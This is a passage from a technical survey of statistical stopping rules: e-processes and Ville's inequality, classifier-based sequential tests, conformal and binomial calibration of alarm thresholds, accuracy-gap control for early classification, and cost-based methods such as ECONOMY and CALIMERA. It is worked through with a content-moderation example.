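| 60% | 2.00 | 0.57 | 0.192 | 16 |
| 80% | 2.67 | 0.29 | 0.087 | 34 |
| 90% | 3.00 | 0.14 | −0.119 | wealth shrinks |

A slightly wrong guess about bad streams barely weakens the test, but one that is too extreme can make it useless. In another simulation by Polson and colleagues, the coin had a 55% chance of heads and the bettor assumed 80%. None of 500 streams reached the threshold in 300 tosses, although the null was false in all of them. A bettor who doesn't know the right split can divide her money among several. The average of several e-processes is also an e-process, and the average of the first three rows is always at least a third of the best. The average therefore needs at most about six more items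 than the 60% split.

Polson and colleagues use such cases to argue for separating three questions: which quantity measures the evidence, why its error guarantee holds and where to put the threshold. A process that stays at 1 for ever is a valid e-process, but it never raises an alarm. Ville's inequality bounds the probability of a false alarm at any threshold, but it does not identify the best threshold. For a yes/no decision at a given moment, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is the prior odds that a stream is harmless, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm relative to a miss. It is 20 on a platform where harmless threads are four times as common as harmful ones and a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss.

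### When the null is a whole set of distributions

So far every harmless stream has had a flag rate of exactly 0.3, which no real platform can ensure. If the true rate is p, the expected multiplier of the likelihood ratio is 4/7 + 10p/7. This is at most 1 for every rate up to 0.3, so the error guarantee still holds for calmer threads. But if harmless heated arguments have a flag rate of 0.4, the expected multiplier is about 1.14, expected wealth after 28 items is about 42, and Ville's inequality no longer applies.

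To protect these threads too, the bettor has to set her odds for the worst harmless case. With a null rate of 0.4, her multipliers are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Growth in a bad stream falls to 0.081 per item, and the expected crossing moves from 16 items to 37. A larger null extends the guarantee to more streams but delays the alarm.

Flag rates lie on a line, so the worst harmless case is easy to find. For a general set of distributions, there may be no single worst case. Universal inference addresses this by using, as the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the highest probability that any distribution in the null gives to the prefix. The result is never larger than the likelihood ratio against whichever harmless distribution is true, so its expected value at any stopping time is at most 1. It may still be expected to rise from one item to the next, in which case it is not a supermartingale.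 Under the general condition in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), a process is an e-process for a set of distributions exactly when each distribution in the set has a test supermartingale that stays at or above the process. Polson and colleagues use a narrower definition of e-process that includes only supermartingales.

Ramdas and Wang show that, for a fixed amount of data and one specified alternative, every null set has a log-optimal e-value. It is again a likelihood ratio, with one distribution representing the whole null. In the example with rates up to 0.4, that distribution has rate 0.4. Recalculating this e-value after every item gives an e-process only in special cases, so e-values that are log-optimal for a fixed batch may not remain valid at every stopping time.

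### From a separating classifier to a stopping rule

Most users of a learned classifier cannot write down a distribution for harmless items. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) presents a test that needs only labelled examples. The setting has a harmless class, one or more classes to catch, and a new stream whose items are drawn independently from one of these classes. Hsu and Shekhar train an ordinary classifier to label each item. The test requires separability, which means that for each class, the classifier outputs the correct label more often than any other. With three or more classes, a classifier can meet this condition and still be wrong most of the time. In one of their experiments, the classifier labelled 48% of harmless items correctly and gave the other two labels to 24% and 27%.

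Before each item, the test finds the most frequent label so far. If that is the harmless label, it places no bet. Otherwise, it bets a share s of its wealth on the most frequent label against the harmless one. Its wealth is multiplied by 1 + s if the next label is the one it bet on, by 1 − s if it is the harmless label, and by 1 if it is any other label. In a harmless stream, the harmless label is more likely than the one the test bets on, so the expected multiplier is at most 1. The best s isn't known in advance, so the test averages the wealth over all values of s between 0 and 1, in practice using a fine grid. It raises the alarm when this average reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α.

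The time to an alarm depends on a gap Δ. In a stream of the class to be caught, Δ is the share of items with the correct label minus the share with the harmless label. Hsu and Shekhar proved that the expected stopping time is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\log\big(1/(\alpha\Delta)\big)}{\Delta^2}$$

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the lower bound on the average number of items the test needs. One experiment used photographs, with aeroplanes as the null and cars and birds as the alternatives. The classifier labelled 81% of birds as birds and 14% as aeroplanes, a gap of 0.67. For simulated data with more overlap, the gap was 0.36. At a 5% false alarm rate, even with the best stake, the test needs on average at least 11 items for the birds and 35 for the simulated data.

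Hsu and Shekhar ran 300 streams at each of ten false alarm rates, and the average stopping times followed the predicted curve after they scaled it to fit the data. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the formula but not its scale. They did not simulate the false alarm rate, saying that many earlier studies of betting tests had already confirmed it empirically.

The test is slow because it assumes so little about the classes. If its labels are the flags of the running example, it uses only the fact that fewer than half the items in a harmless stream are flagged, not that the rate is 0.3. The best stake is then 20% and the growth is only 0.020 per item, so an alarm at 20 takes at least 149 items on average, compared with 16 when the test uses the 0.3 rate. It is therefore better to use the harmless flag rate when it is known reliably.

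The proof also requires that the harmless label be the most probable one at every step of a harmless stream, whatever came before. A classifier that misreads one lengthy shot in a harmless video breaks this requirement, because the bet wins again on each near-identical frame.

### How much training data the test needs

A larger training set can shorten the stopping time by widening the gap, but Hsu and Shekhar's results on this are theoretical. The number of examples per class that suffices for a separable classifier grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is now the smallest gap that the best classifier of the chosen type achieves between any two classes. They also proved that a test needs at least log(1/α)/J examples per class if it keeps its guarantees when the classes swap names. J is the sum of the average log-likelihood ratios per item in both directions for the two most similar classes. In the running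 example J is 0.192 + 0.184 = 0.376, so the minimum at α = 5% is 8 examples per class. Training a neural network takes far more than that, so the bound has little practical effect.

Another theorem gives a lower bound on the worst-case probability that a stream of the class to be caught is still unflagged after n items. The bound falls as the training set grows and as the family of classifiers becomes richer, but not to zero, because similar classes take time to tell apart even with unlimited training data. Hsu and Shekhar did not vary the training set systematically, so their experiments do not show how many fewer items would be needed with another thousand training examples.

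Averaging the wealth from two classifiers keeps the error guarantee, and in a simulation an average with weights of 10% and 90% stopped sooner than a single classifier. Those weights were chosen knowing which classifier was better, and finding good weights during a stream remains an open problem.

### Quantities that look like e-processes

The maximum of two e-processes is usually not an e-process. Polson and colleagues give the example of two people betting on a fair coin, one always on heads and the other always on tails. After one toss, the richer of the two always has 2 units, so the expected maximum is 2. A user who watches several e-processes can average them or raise the threshold for each, for example to 40 for two processes at 5%.

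*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a method that samples answers from a language model until it can certify one as the most probable. The leading answer can change during sampling, and new answers keep appearing. The method gives every answer its own e-process, so it keeps all its evidence when the leader changes, and it limits the probability of ever certifying an answer that isn't the most probable.

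Hsu and Shekhar deliberately use a maximum to detect a harmless stream that turns bad partway through. They start a new bet at every item and raise the alarm when any bet reaches 1/α. The guarantee becomes that, in a stream that stays harmless, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α items. With a threshold of 20, that average may be as short as 20 items, so a long harmless stream can be almost certain to produce a false alarm.

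The likelihood ratio against the best-fitting alternative has a similar flaw. After one flagged item, the best-fitting flag rate is 100%, and the ratio is 1/0.3 = 3.33. After one unflagged item, it is 1/0.7 = 1.43. The expected value after one item in a harmless stream is therefore 0.3 × 3.33 + 0.7 × 1.43 = 2. In the fair-coin simulation, this ratio reached 20 for 22.5% of the coins, compared with 4.2% for the true likelihood ratio.

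The normalised maximum likelihood code, used in data compression, corrects this by dividing by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1. The constant depends on the length of the stream, so the code doesn't work when the horizon is unknown. For example, after one tail, it gives a second tail a probability of 0.800 if the stream has two tosses and 0.785 if it has seven. The valid method is to estimate the rate from earlier items only and then bet on the next one.

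The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, but the conversion does not work in reverse. A p-value of 0.05 does not give an e-value of 20, because the reciprocal of a p-value has an infinite expected value under the null. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), on choosing the settings of an already trained model with error guarantees, multiplies e-values from successive rounds because p-values lose their validity when the data determine when to stop.

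Bayes factors compare the average probability of the data under the alternative with the average under the null. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that they are unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions, though some statisticians have held that stopping rules can never affect them. When the null is a single distribution, the Bayes factor is an e-process. When the null is a set of distributions, the false alarm rate is controlled only on average across harmless streams, so heated threads may have a rate well above 5% while calm threads stay far below it.

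The most likely mistake in practice is using a classifier's raw odds. If 80% of the training streams were bad, the odds start at 4 before the first item arrives. They need to grow only fivefold to reach 20, so a threshold of 20 limits false alarms to 20% instead of 5%. Dividing by the prior odds corrects the starting value, but errors in the estimated ratio can still raise its expected value above 1 in harmless streams.

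## Calibrating a stopping threshold on held-out examples

The anytime-valid guarantee depends on an assumption about harmless streams, such as a flag rate of at most 0.3. For a learned classifier, that rate is usually an estimate. To calibrate the threshold instead, the user runs the whole stopping rule on labelled streams held out from training, counts its errors, and chooses a threshold at which there are acceptably few. The score can be any number that tends to be higher for bad streams, and need not be a probability or a likelihood ratio.

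Correlated items within a stream do not cause difficulty, because the whole stream counts as one example. Near-identical frames can raise a harmless video's score, but they also raise the scores of the harmless calibration videos, so the threshold is higher too.

### One threshold on the highest score

Suppose a classifier scores a thread after every post, and a moderator flags the thread the first time its score s exceeds a threshold c. The score exceeds c at some point exactly when the highest score in the thread exceeds c:

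$$P(s_t>c \text{ for some } t)=P\left(\max_t s_t>c\right)$$

The right-hand side contains only one number per stream, the highest score, so there are no repeated looks to correct for. If at most 5% of harmless threads have a highest score above c, the moderator flags at most 5% of them, however often he checks. The highest score so far can only rise, so he has also flagged at most 5% by any earlier post. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to monitor AI agents step by step, and *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) proves the same guarantee for a detector of AI-generated video.

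Recalibrating the threshold after every post looks more precise, since the highest of two scores is usually lower than the highest of 28, but it breaks the guarantee. Suppose the scores in a harmless thread are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. After one post, 5% of threads are above 0.95. After two posts, 5% have a highest score above 0.975. A moderator who uses 0.95 at the first post and 0.975 at the second flags 7.4% of harmless threads, because some threads cross the lower line early and never reach the higher one. If he continues in this way for 28 posts, he flags

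$$1-0.95^{\,1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{28}}\approx 18.2\%$$

of them. A single threshold of 0.998, set on the highest of all 28 scores, flags 5%. Cakiroglu and colleagues prove that recalibration exceeds the target whenever a stream can cross an early threshold and still finish below the last one.

The method also works with a likelihood ratio as the score. In the running example, by item 28, the threshold of 20 from Ville's inequality gives a false alarm rate of 3.3%, below the 5% allowed, and flags 86% of bad streams. Calibration on a very large number of harmless streams would lower the threshold to about 13.5, raising the false alarm rate to 5.0% and the share of bad streams flagged to 88%. Sadhuka and colleagues calibrate a threshold for an estimated ratio, using one part of their labelled data to learn the ratio and another to set the threshold. Calibration limits false alarms even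 if the estimated ratio is badly wrong, but a bad estimate catches fewer failures.

### Setting the threshold with few examples

The lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of a limited sample of harmless streams can have a true false alarm rate above 5%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this way of choosing a threshold in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each, with about half of the examples harmless. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true false alarm rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better. More generally, Farzaneh and Simeone explain in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* that a setting can look good on a sample because of chance variation in that sample.

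*Conformal risk control* corrects for this by counting one extra error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give the rule for general losses. For false alarms, if a threshold flags k of n harmless calibration streams, the rule accepts it when

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

With 99 harmless calibration streams and a 5% target, the threshold may flag at most 4 of them. Each stream is scored by its highest score, and the threshold is the fifth-highest of these 99 values. A new harmless stream then has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This requires only that the 100 streams are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new stream is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the 100, and it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five.

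That 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a user has only one set. With 99 streams, 44% of calibration sets produce a threshold whose actual false alarm rate is above 5%, and one in ten produces a rate above 7.9%. Larger sets reduce the spread. One experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues measured the share of polyp pixels that a medical image model missed, with a target of 10%. Calibrating on 1,000 images gave an average loss of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. In an object-labelling task with 4,000 calibration images, the standard deviation was 0.52 points.

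A user who wants confidence in a particular threshold can use a binomial rule. Tong and colleagues published it for ordinary classifiers, and Sadhuka and colleagues apply it to the highest score in a stream. The user chooses a target false alarm rate α and a tolerated probability δ of accepting a threshold whose true rate exceeds α. The rule accepts a threshold that flags k of n harmless calibration streams if a false alarm rate of α would produce k or fewer flags with probability at most δ.

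The strictest usable threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, which flags none of the calibration streams. Its true false alarm rate is above 9% only if all n calibration streams scored below the value that 9% of harmless streams exceed. The probability of that is 0.91ⁿ, which first falls below 1% at n = 49. Keeping the chance of a false alarm rate above α = 9% to at most δ = 1% therefore takes at least 49 harmless streams. With fewer, the procedure of Sadhuka and colleagues sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. They also note that the average false alarm rate is at most α + δ, here 10%.

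The table compares the two rules for a 5% false alarm target, with δ also set to 5% for the binomial rule.

| Harmless calibration streams | Flags allowed, conformal risk control | Flags allowed, binomial rule |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | no usable threshold |
| 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 99 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 |

The two rules differ considerably with 99 streams, because the extra confidence requires a threshold high enough to flag only one of them, but the difference is small with 1,000 streams.

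In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) apply both kinds of control to a single fixed threshold on a raw safety score, with a different confidence bound for the second. They suggest the high-probability version when even one violation would be serious and there are enough examples. They also calibrate on unsafe streams to limit the share that the monitor misses. This limit, which an e-process cannot guarantee, comes with more false alarms.

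Their threshold stays the same over time, although a score may drift up or down as a text gets longer. To allow for this drift, the user can subtract a typical curve from the score, or transform it differently at each step, as long as they fix the transformation before scoring the calibration streams. The identity then applies to the highest transformed score.

### Counting the answers that early stopping loses

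Many classifiers that decide early have no harmless class. A program that identifies a song from its first seconds chooses among thousands of titles, and its user wants to know how many correct answers it loses by stopping early. *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (Ringel, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calibrates a rule for this case that stops when the classifier's confidence in its current answer reaches a threshold.

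The *accuracy gap* is the share of streams that the classifier gets right on the full input but wrong at the early decision. Streams that it gets right early but wrong on the full input do not offset these losses, so the gap is never smaller than the drop in accuracy. Streams that it gets wrong both times do not count toward the gap, so a small gap does not mean that the classifier is accurate.

Raising the threshold does not always shrink the accuracy gap. Suppose a classifier is right after two sentences of a document, wrong after five and right again at the end. A higher threshold that moves the stop from sentence 2 to sentence 5 turns a correct answer into an error. Conformal risk control requires that a stricter setting never increase the loss on any example. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible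 value. They fix this by assigning each threshold the worst loss at any stricter threshold, which works well only if the loss is nearly monotone.

Ringel and colleagues instead use *Learn-then-Test*, a general method for choosing settings by hypothesis testing. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the accuracy gap is above the target α. The test counts the calibration streams on which early stopping lost a correct answer. The p-value is the probability of that many losses or fewer if the true gap were α, and the threshold passes if the p-value is at most δ. With 100 streams, a 10% target and δ = 1%, a threshold passes only if it lost at most 3 correct answers.

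Testing 100 thresholds separately would give bad ones many chances to pass. Ringel and colleagues therefore test them in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ, so no further correction is needed. *Calibrated Early Termination with Bounded Optimality Gaps for Constrained Vector Search* (2026) uses the same argument to decide when a database search can end early. Its tests start with the rule that waits for the last checkpoint and move to riskier rules that need less computation.

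### Errors among the early stops

This procedure limits the accuracy gap averaged over all streams, which Ringel and colleagues call *marginal* control. The average can hide a large gap among early answers. Suppose a rule answers a tenth of questions immediately, losing half of the correct answers there and none on the rest. Its overall gap is 5%, but its gap among the immediate answers is 50%, so a user who sees one of them has little reason to trust it.

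Ringel and colleagues propose a *conditional* guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the accuracy gap among all streams stopped by time t is at most α, for every t at which the rule has begun to stop streams. They cite earlier results showing that no useful rule can achieve the stronger guarantee of controlling the gap at each separate moment, or for each individual stream, without unrealistic assumptions about the data.

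The conditional rule has a separate confidence threshold for each time step. With ten steps, 101 possible values per step and the option of not stopping, there are about 10²⁰ combinations, too many to test. Ringel and colleagues therefore split the calibration set in two.

The method uses one half of the held-out examples to find promising thresholds. Starting at the first time step, it picks the lowest threshold that keeps the observed gap among the streams stopped so far at or below α. If no threshold does, the rule does not stop at that step. The method then moves to the next step, keeping the earlier thresholds fixed.

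The procedure uses the other half to test these thresholds in reverse order. It begins with a rule that may stop only at the last step, then permits stopping at the last two steps, and so on towards the start. At each step from the first permitted one onwards, it tests the gap among the streams stopped by that step, and a version must pass all of these tests. The procedure ends at the first failure and keeps the last version that passed.

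The reverse order puts the hardest tests last, because few streams stop in the first steps. With α = 10% and δ = 1%, a test needs at least 44 stopped streams to pass, even if none of them lost a correct answer.

Without the second stage, the thresholds only roughly meet the target. In an ablation on reading comprehension, their conditional gaps were centred on the 10% target instead of staying below it. Tong and colleagues found a similar result for thresholds tuned to the observed error.

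### Results on five datasets and a reading task

Ringel and colleagues tested both rules with a recurrent network on five datasets. Tiselac and Crop contain satellite images of land cover and crops over time, ElectricDevices contains readings from electrical devices, PenDigits contains handwritten digits recorded as pen movements, and WalkingSittingStanding contains smartphone motion data. The target gap was 10% with δ = 1%, and the results are averages over 100 random splits. The halt time is the share of the stream that the rule read before stopping.

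| Dataset (accuracy on full input) | Rule | Accuracy at stop | Gap, earliest 20% of stops | Gap, all streams | Mean halt time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiselac (81.6%) | Marginal | 75.7% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 0.209 |
| | Conditional | 77.1% | 6.4% | 8.5% | 0.215 |
| ElectricDevices (87.3%) | Marginal | 80.9% | 11.7% | 7.9% | 0.471 |
| | Conditional | 82.5% | 3.0% | 7.5% | 0.552 |
| PenDigits (98.9%) | Marginal | 91.2% | 8.6% | 8.0% | 0.446 |
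| | Conditional | 94.0% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 0.567 |
| Crop (67.3%) | Marginal | 60.8% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 0.580 |
| | Conditional | 64.2% | 5.7% | 7.9% | 0.450 |
| WalkingSittingStanding (96.2%) | Marginal | 88.4% | 0.4% | 7.9% | 0.125 |
| | Conditional | 90.1% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.061 |

Both rules kept the average overall gap below 10% on every dataset. Among the earliest fifth of stops, the marginal rule's gap exceeded 10% on ElectricDevices and Crop. The conditional rule's highest gap there was 6.4%.

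The conditional rule also stopped sooner on average than the marginal rule on Crop and WalkingSittingStanding, although its guarantee is stronger. Ringel and colleagues attribute this to its separate thresholds for each time step, since the marginal rule has only one. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the stronger guarantee. On WalkingSittingStanding, the conditional rule read only 6% of the stream, which gives the paper's headline figure of 94% of time steps saved, but accuracy fell from 96.2% to 90.1%.

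The trade-off is easier to see in the reading task. A language model, Vicuna-13B, answered multiple-choice questions about long documents, which it received in ten parts. Its confidence was the highest probability it gave to any of the four options. Ringel and colleagues used 3,073 questions for calibration and 1,536 for testing. The marginal rule saved 52% of the reading on average (mean halt time 0.483), but it stopped on many questions after the first part, and its gap among early stops tended to be above 10%. The conditional rule kept the gap below 10% at every step but saved only 17% (mean halt time 0.831). A user who needs reliable early answers gives up most of the saving here, and would lose little by reading the whole document.

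### Fewer labels and other stopping signals

A shortage of labels can prevent early stops entirely, as the minimum of 44 stopped streams suggests. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, add unlabelled streams. A model supplies the missing labels, and a small labelled set measures how far those labels distort the estimated loss. With N unlabelled and n labelled streams, the estimate is

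$$\frac1N\sum_{j}\tilde L_j+\frac1n\sum_{i}\left(L_i-\tilde L_i\right)$$

where L is the loss with the true label and $\tilde L$ the loss with the model's label. The second term removes the bias on average, however poor the model's labels are. Good labels make the estimate less noisy, since L and $\tilde L$ then rarely differ.

The test on film reviews used 50,000 unlabelled reviews and a language model that was right about 93% of the time. With 300 labelled reviews, a version designed for yes/no losses stopped earlier than calibration on the labels alone at most of the time steps, while a general version with an exact guarantee never stopped early. With 4,000 labels, the general version did better than using the labels alone, and the yes/no version lost its advantage. A third version, based on a normal approximation, stopped earliest with 300 labels. But in a separate image experiment with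 130 labels, it missed its target in 18% of trials instead of the permitted 10%, so its savings are partly due to a weaker guarantee.

Other researchers have applied the same calibration to language models that write out long reasoning before answering. According to *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), a method called Thought Calibration trains small classifiers on the model's internal activations and sets their stopping threshold with Learn-then-Test. Another method, Conformal Thinking, compares several signals and finds that none is the most efficient at every risk level. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* also certifies a fixed number of tokens (the word pieces a language model produces) with the same kind of guarantee, as a baseline that a learned stopping rule must beat to be worth its complexity.

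Two papers from 2026 revisit conformal risk control for losses like the accuracy gap, which can rise as the threshold gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee needs only stability, meaning roughly that adding or removing one example barely affects the loss at the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that with a grid of m thresholds and n calibration examples, the excess over the target is at most of order √(log m / n). For 100 thresholds and 3,000 examples this is about 0.04, so unless the constant factor is small, the excess could be large compared with a 10% target.

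### What the guarantee needs

The calibration streams and the new streams have to be exchangeable. Posts within a thread can depend on one another in any way, but a calibration set of last year's threads may not represent this year's. Ringel and colleagues list their assumption of independent, identically distributed streams as a limitation. In the video study by Cakiroglu and colleagues, the false alarm rate rose to 6.8%, above the 5% target, when the test videos came from a different dataset.

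The guarantee also limits only the average false-alarm rate across harmless threads. If 10% of harmless threads are heated arguments, a rule can flag 30% of them and still have an overall rate of 5%, provided it flags only 2.2% of the calm ones. Calibrating on heated threads alone fixes this, but it takes at least 59 of them to support a 5% limit with 95% confidence. Ville's inequality limits the false-alarm rate for every kind of thread that the null includes, but it requires a correct model of each.

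The horizon must be bounded, and the calibration streams must be about as long as the new ones. In the example with evenly spread scores, the threshold of 0.998 flags 5% of harmless threads with 28 posts, 9.8% of those with 56 and 40% of those with 280, because each post is another chance to exceed the threshold. The likelihood ratio is less sensitive to length. With its calibrated threshold of 13.5, the false alarm rate rises only from 5.0% to about 5.6% even if threads never end.

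If somebody ends a stream early, the limit on false alarms still holds, because the highest score in part of a thread cannot exceed the highest score in all of it. The accuracy-gap guarantee no longer applies, because it covers only answers given when the rule stops. If a user demands an answer after the second part of a document, for example, the calibration does not limit how often that answer is wrong.

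## Minimising the combined cost of errors and delay

The SPRT, the e-process and calibration are all used to decide quickly without exceeding a chosen error rate, such as 5%. Researchers on early classification of time series, meaning streams of measurements such as heart rates or engine noise, often instead assign a penalty to each kind of mistake and to delay, and look for the rule with the lowest total penalty.

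In the running example, the better rule depends on how a platform weighs errors against delay. The SPRT with a forced decision at item 28 makes about one more mistake per hundred streams than the fixed-horizon test with curtailment, but it reads about seven fewer items per stream if harmless and bad streams are equally common. The SPRT is therefore the better choice unless a mistake is worse than reading about 700 extra items.

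### Average cost and the best moment to decide

Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020), in *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms*, ask the user for two functions in the same unit, for example dollars. The misclassification cost $C_m(\hat y\,|\,y)$ is the price of answering $\hat y$ when the true class is $y$. The delay cost $C_d(t)$ is the price of answering at time t, and it never falls as t grows. Over N test streams, the *average cost* of a rule is

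$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(C_m(\hat y_i\,|\,y_i)+C_d(\hat t_i)\Big)$$

where $\hat t_i$ is the moment at which the rule stops on stream i. In their survey of the field, Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, call this the most appropriate criterion for both training and testing. The prices need not be symmetric. In maintenance, overlooking a critical fault costs far more than an unnecessary inspection, and in misinformation detection a missed rumour and a wrongly flagged post rarely do equal harm.

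Each stream also has an *optimal decision time*, when the sum of the two costs is lowest. Suppose a mistake costs 100, each post read costs 3, and a classifier is wrong about a thread until the fourth post and right from then on. The optimal time is the fourth post, at a cost of 12. If the classifier never gets the thread right, the optimal time is the first post, since waiting only adds to the delay cost. Nobody can know the optimal time until the stream is over, so a practical rule has to estimate from the prefix whether it has arrived.

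### Confidence as a trigger

Most systems of this kind use a classifier to give class probabilities for each prefix and a separate *trigger function* to decide when to release the current prediction. The simplest trigger function is a confidence threshold like the one Ringel and colleagues calibrate, but the user picks the value with the lowest average cost on training streams.

Mori, Mendiburu and colleagues (2017) proposed a more flexible rule, which stops as soon as this weighted sum is positive:

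$$a\,p_1+b\,p_2+c\,(t/T)$$

Here $p_1$ is the highest class probability, $p_2$ is its lead over the second highest, t/T is the share of the stream that has arrived, and training sets the weights a, b and c. With two classes, $p_2 = 2p_1-1$, so for ordinary weights the rule is a confidence threshold that changes linearly with t/T. Another method, TEASER, adds a second classifier to assess whether the current prediction is reliable. TEASER stops when the same reliable prediction has come up several times in a row.

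These rules are myopic because they use only the evidence so far. Suppose two threads both have a confidence of 70%. If threads like the first usually become clear within two posts and threads like the second never do, it is better to wait on the first and decide on the second now, but a confidence threshold leads to the same choice for both.

### Forecasting the cost of waiting

ECONOMY is a family of methods that forecast the cost of waiting. ECONOMY-γ, the version that did best in tests by Achenchabe and colleagues, uses a separate classifier for each checkpoint, such as every 5% of the stream. At each checkpoint, it sorts held-out streams into equal-sized groups by the classifier's probability for one of the two classes. For each group, it records how often the classifier is wrong and which groups the streams move to at the next checkpoint. Given a new stream, it finds the current group,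 chains these movements together to forecast the stream's group at every later checkpoint, and computes the expected cost of deciding there. It decides immediately if no later checkpoint has a lower expected cost.

In this example, threads fall into three groups, with a low, middle or high probability of being bad. A wrong verdict costs 100, and waiting for each further post costs 5. The classifier misjudges 10% of threads in the low and high groups and 40% of those in the middle group. With each new post, 30% of middle threads move to the low group, 30% to the high group and 40% stay, while threads in the low and high groups don't move. The thread being judged is in the middle group.

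| Further posts before deciding | Chance of still being in the middle | Expected cost of a mistake | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40.0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 40% | 22.0 | 5 | 27.0 |
| 2 | 16% | 14.8 | 10 | 24.8 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 11.9 | 15 | 26.9 |

The expected total cost is lowest two posts from now, so ECONOMY waits. If the next post moves the thread to the high group, deciding then has an expected cost of 10 and waiting for another post would raise it to 15, so ECONOMY flags the thread one post earlier than it had forecast. If the thread stays in the middle group instead, the same table applies again and ECONOMY keeps waiting. The cost of posts already read doesn't affect the decision, because it is the same whatever happens next.

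Achenchabe and colleagues compared ECONOMY-γ with Mori and colleagues' rule on 45 datasets, with all classes merged into two. They tuned both for average cost over a wide range of delay costs. ECONOMY-γ had significantly lower average cost at every delay cost except the three lowest, where waiting added almost nothing. They also compared the rules at one delay cost per dataset, which they describe as the one most favourable to Mori and colleagues' rule. However, their formula selects the delay cost at which that rule loses by the most, so the comparison across all delay costs is better evidence.

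They also tested whether forecasting was responsible for the ECONOMY methods' advantage over the rule by Mori and colleagues. When they limited the methods to looking one checkpoint ahead, the advantage was no longer significant.

### Working backwards from the deadline

ECONOMY's forecast somewhat overestimates the cost of waiting. The 24.8 in the table is the cost of deciding after exactly two posts, but the rule can stop after one if the thread becomes clear. If the deadline is far off, the expected cost V of waiting with this option satisfies V = 5 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4V, which gives 18.3.

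Backward induction takes this freedom into account. It starts at the deadline, where the only option is to decide, and works towards the start. Let g(s) be the expected cost of deciding in state s, λ the price of one more item and h the number of items that can still arrive. The lowest achievable cost is

$$V_0(s)=g(s),\qquad V_h(s)=\min\big\{\,g(s),\;\lambda+\mathbb{E}[V_{h-1}(s')]\,\big\}$$

where s′ is the state after the next item. The best rule stops as soon as g(s) is no larger than the second term.

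In this version of the running example, the deadline is three posts, harmless and bad threads are equally common, any mistake costs 100 and each post costs 3. After one flagged and one unflagged post, the likelihood ratio is 8/7 and the thread is bad with probability 0.533, so flagging the thread has an expected cost of 46.7. Reading the last post lowers the expected cost of a mistake to 35.3. Adding 3 for the post gives a total of 38.3, so reading it is better. The rest of the table is calculated in the same way, from the top down.

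| Posts read | Flagged so far | Cost of deciding now | Cost of reading on | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 20.0 | 23.0 | decide |
| 2 | 1 | 46.7 | 38.3 | read on |
| 2 | 0 | 24.6 | 27.6 | decide |
| 1 | 1 | 33.3 | 32.2 | read on |
| 1 | 0 | 36.4 | 33.2 | read on |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 35.8 | read on |

The best rule reads two posts, decides if they agree, and otherwise uses the third to settle it. After one flagged post, an ECONOMY-style rule would stop, even with a perfectly accurate forecast, because stopping has an expected cost of 33.3, compared with 36.3 for deciding after exactly one more post and 33.7 after exactly two more. Reading on under the best rule has a lower expected cost, 32.2, because a second flagged post would make the third unnecessary. The difference is small when averaged over all threads, at 36.3 for the ECONOMY-style rule and 35.8 for the best one.

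The exact probabilities that this calculation needs are unknown for learned classifiers. CALIMERA (Bilski and Jastrzębska, 2023) uses regression instead. Its models predict the lowest cost reachable later minus the cost of deciding now, and it decides as soon as the prediction is positive. Training runs from the last checkpoint to the first, so the training target at each checkpoint can use the predictions for the next one.

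A later variant, Deep-Calimera, takes its targets directly from the costs along each finished stream, subtracting the current cost from the lowest later cost. If the costs of deciding at four checkpoints were 40, 42, 25 and 30, the targets for the first three would be −15, −17 and +5, so the model would learn to wait at the first checkpoint even though deciding at the second costs more. But the lowest later cost can be reliably identified only in hindsight, so these targets make waiting look slightly better than it is.

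### FIRMBOUND

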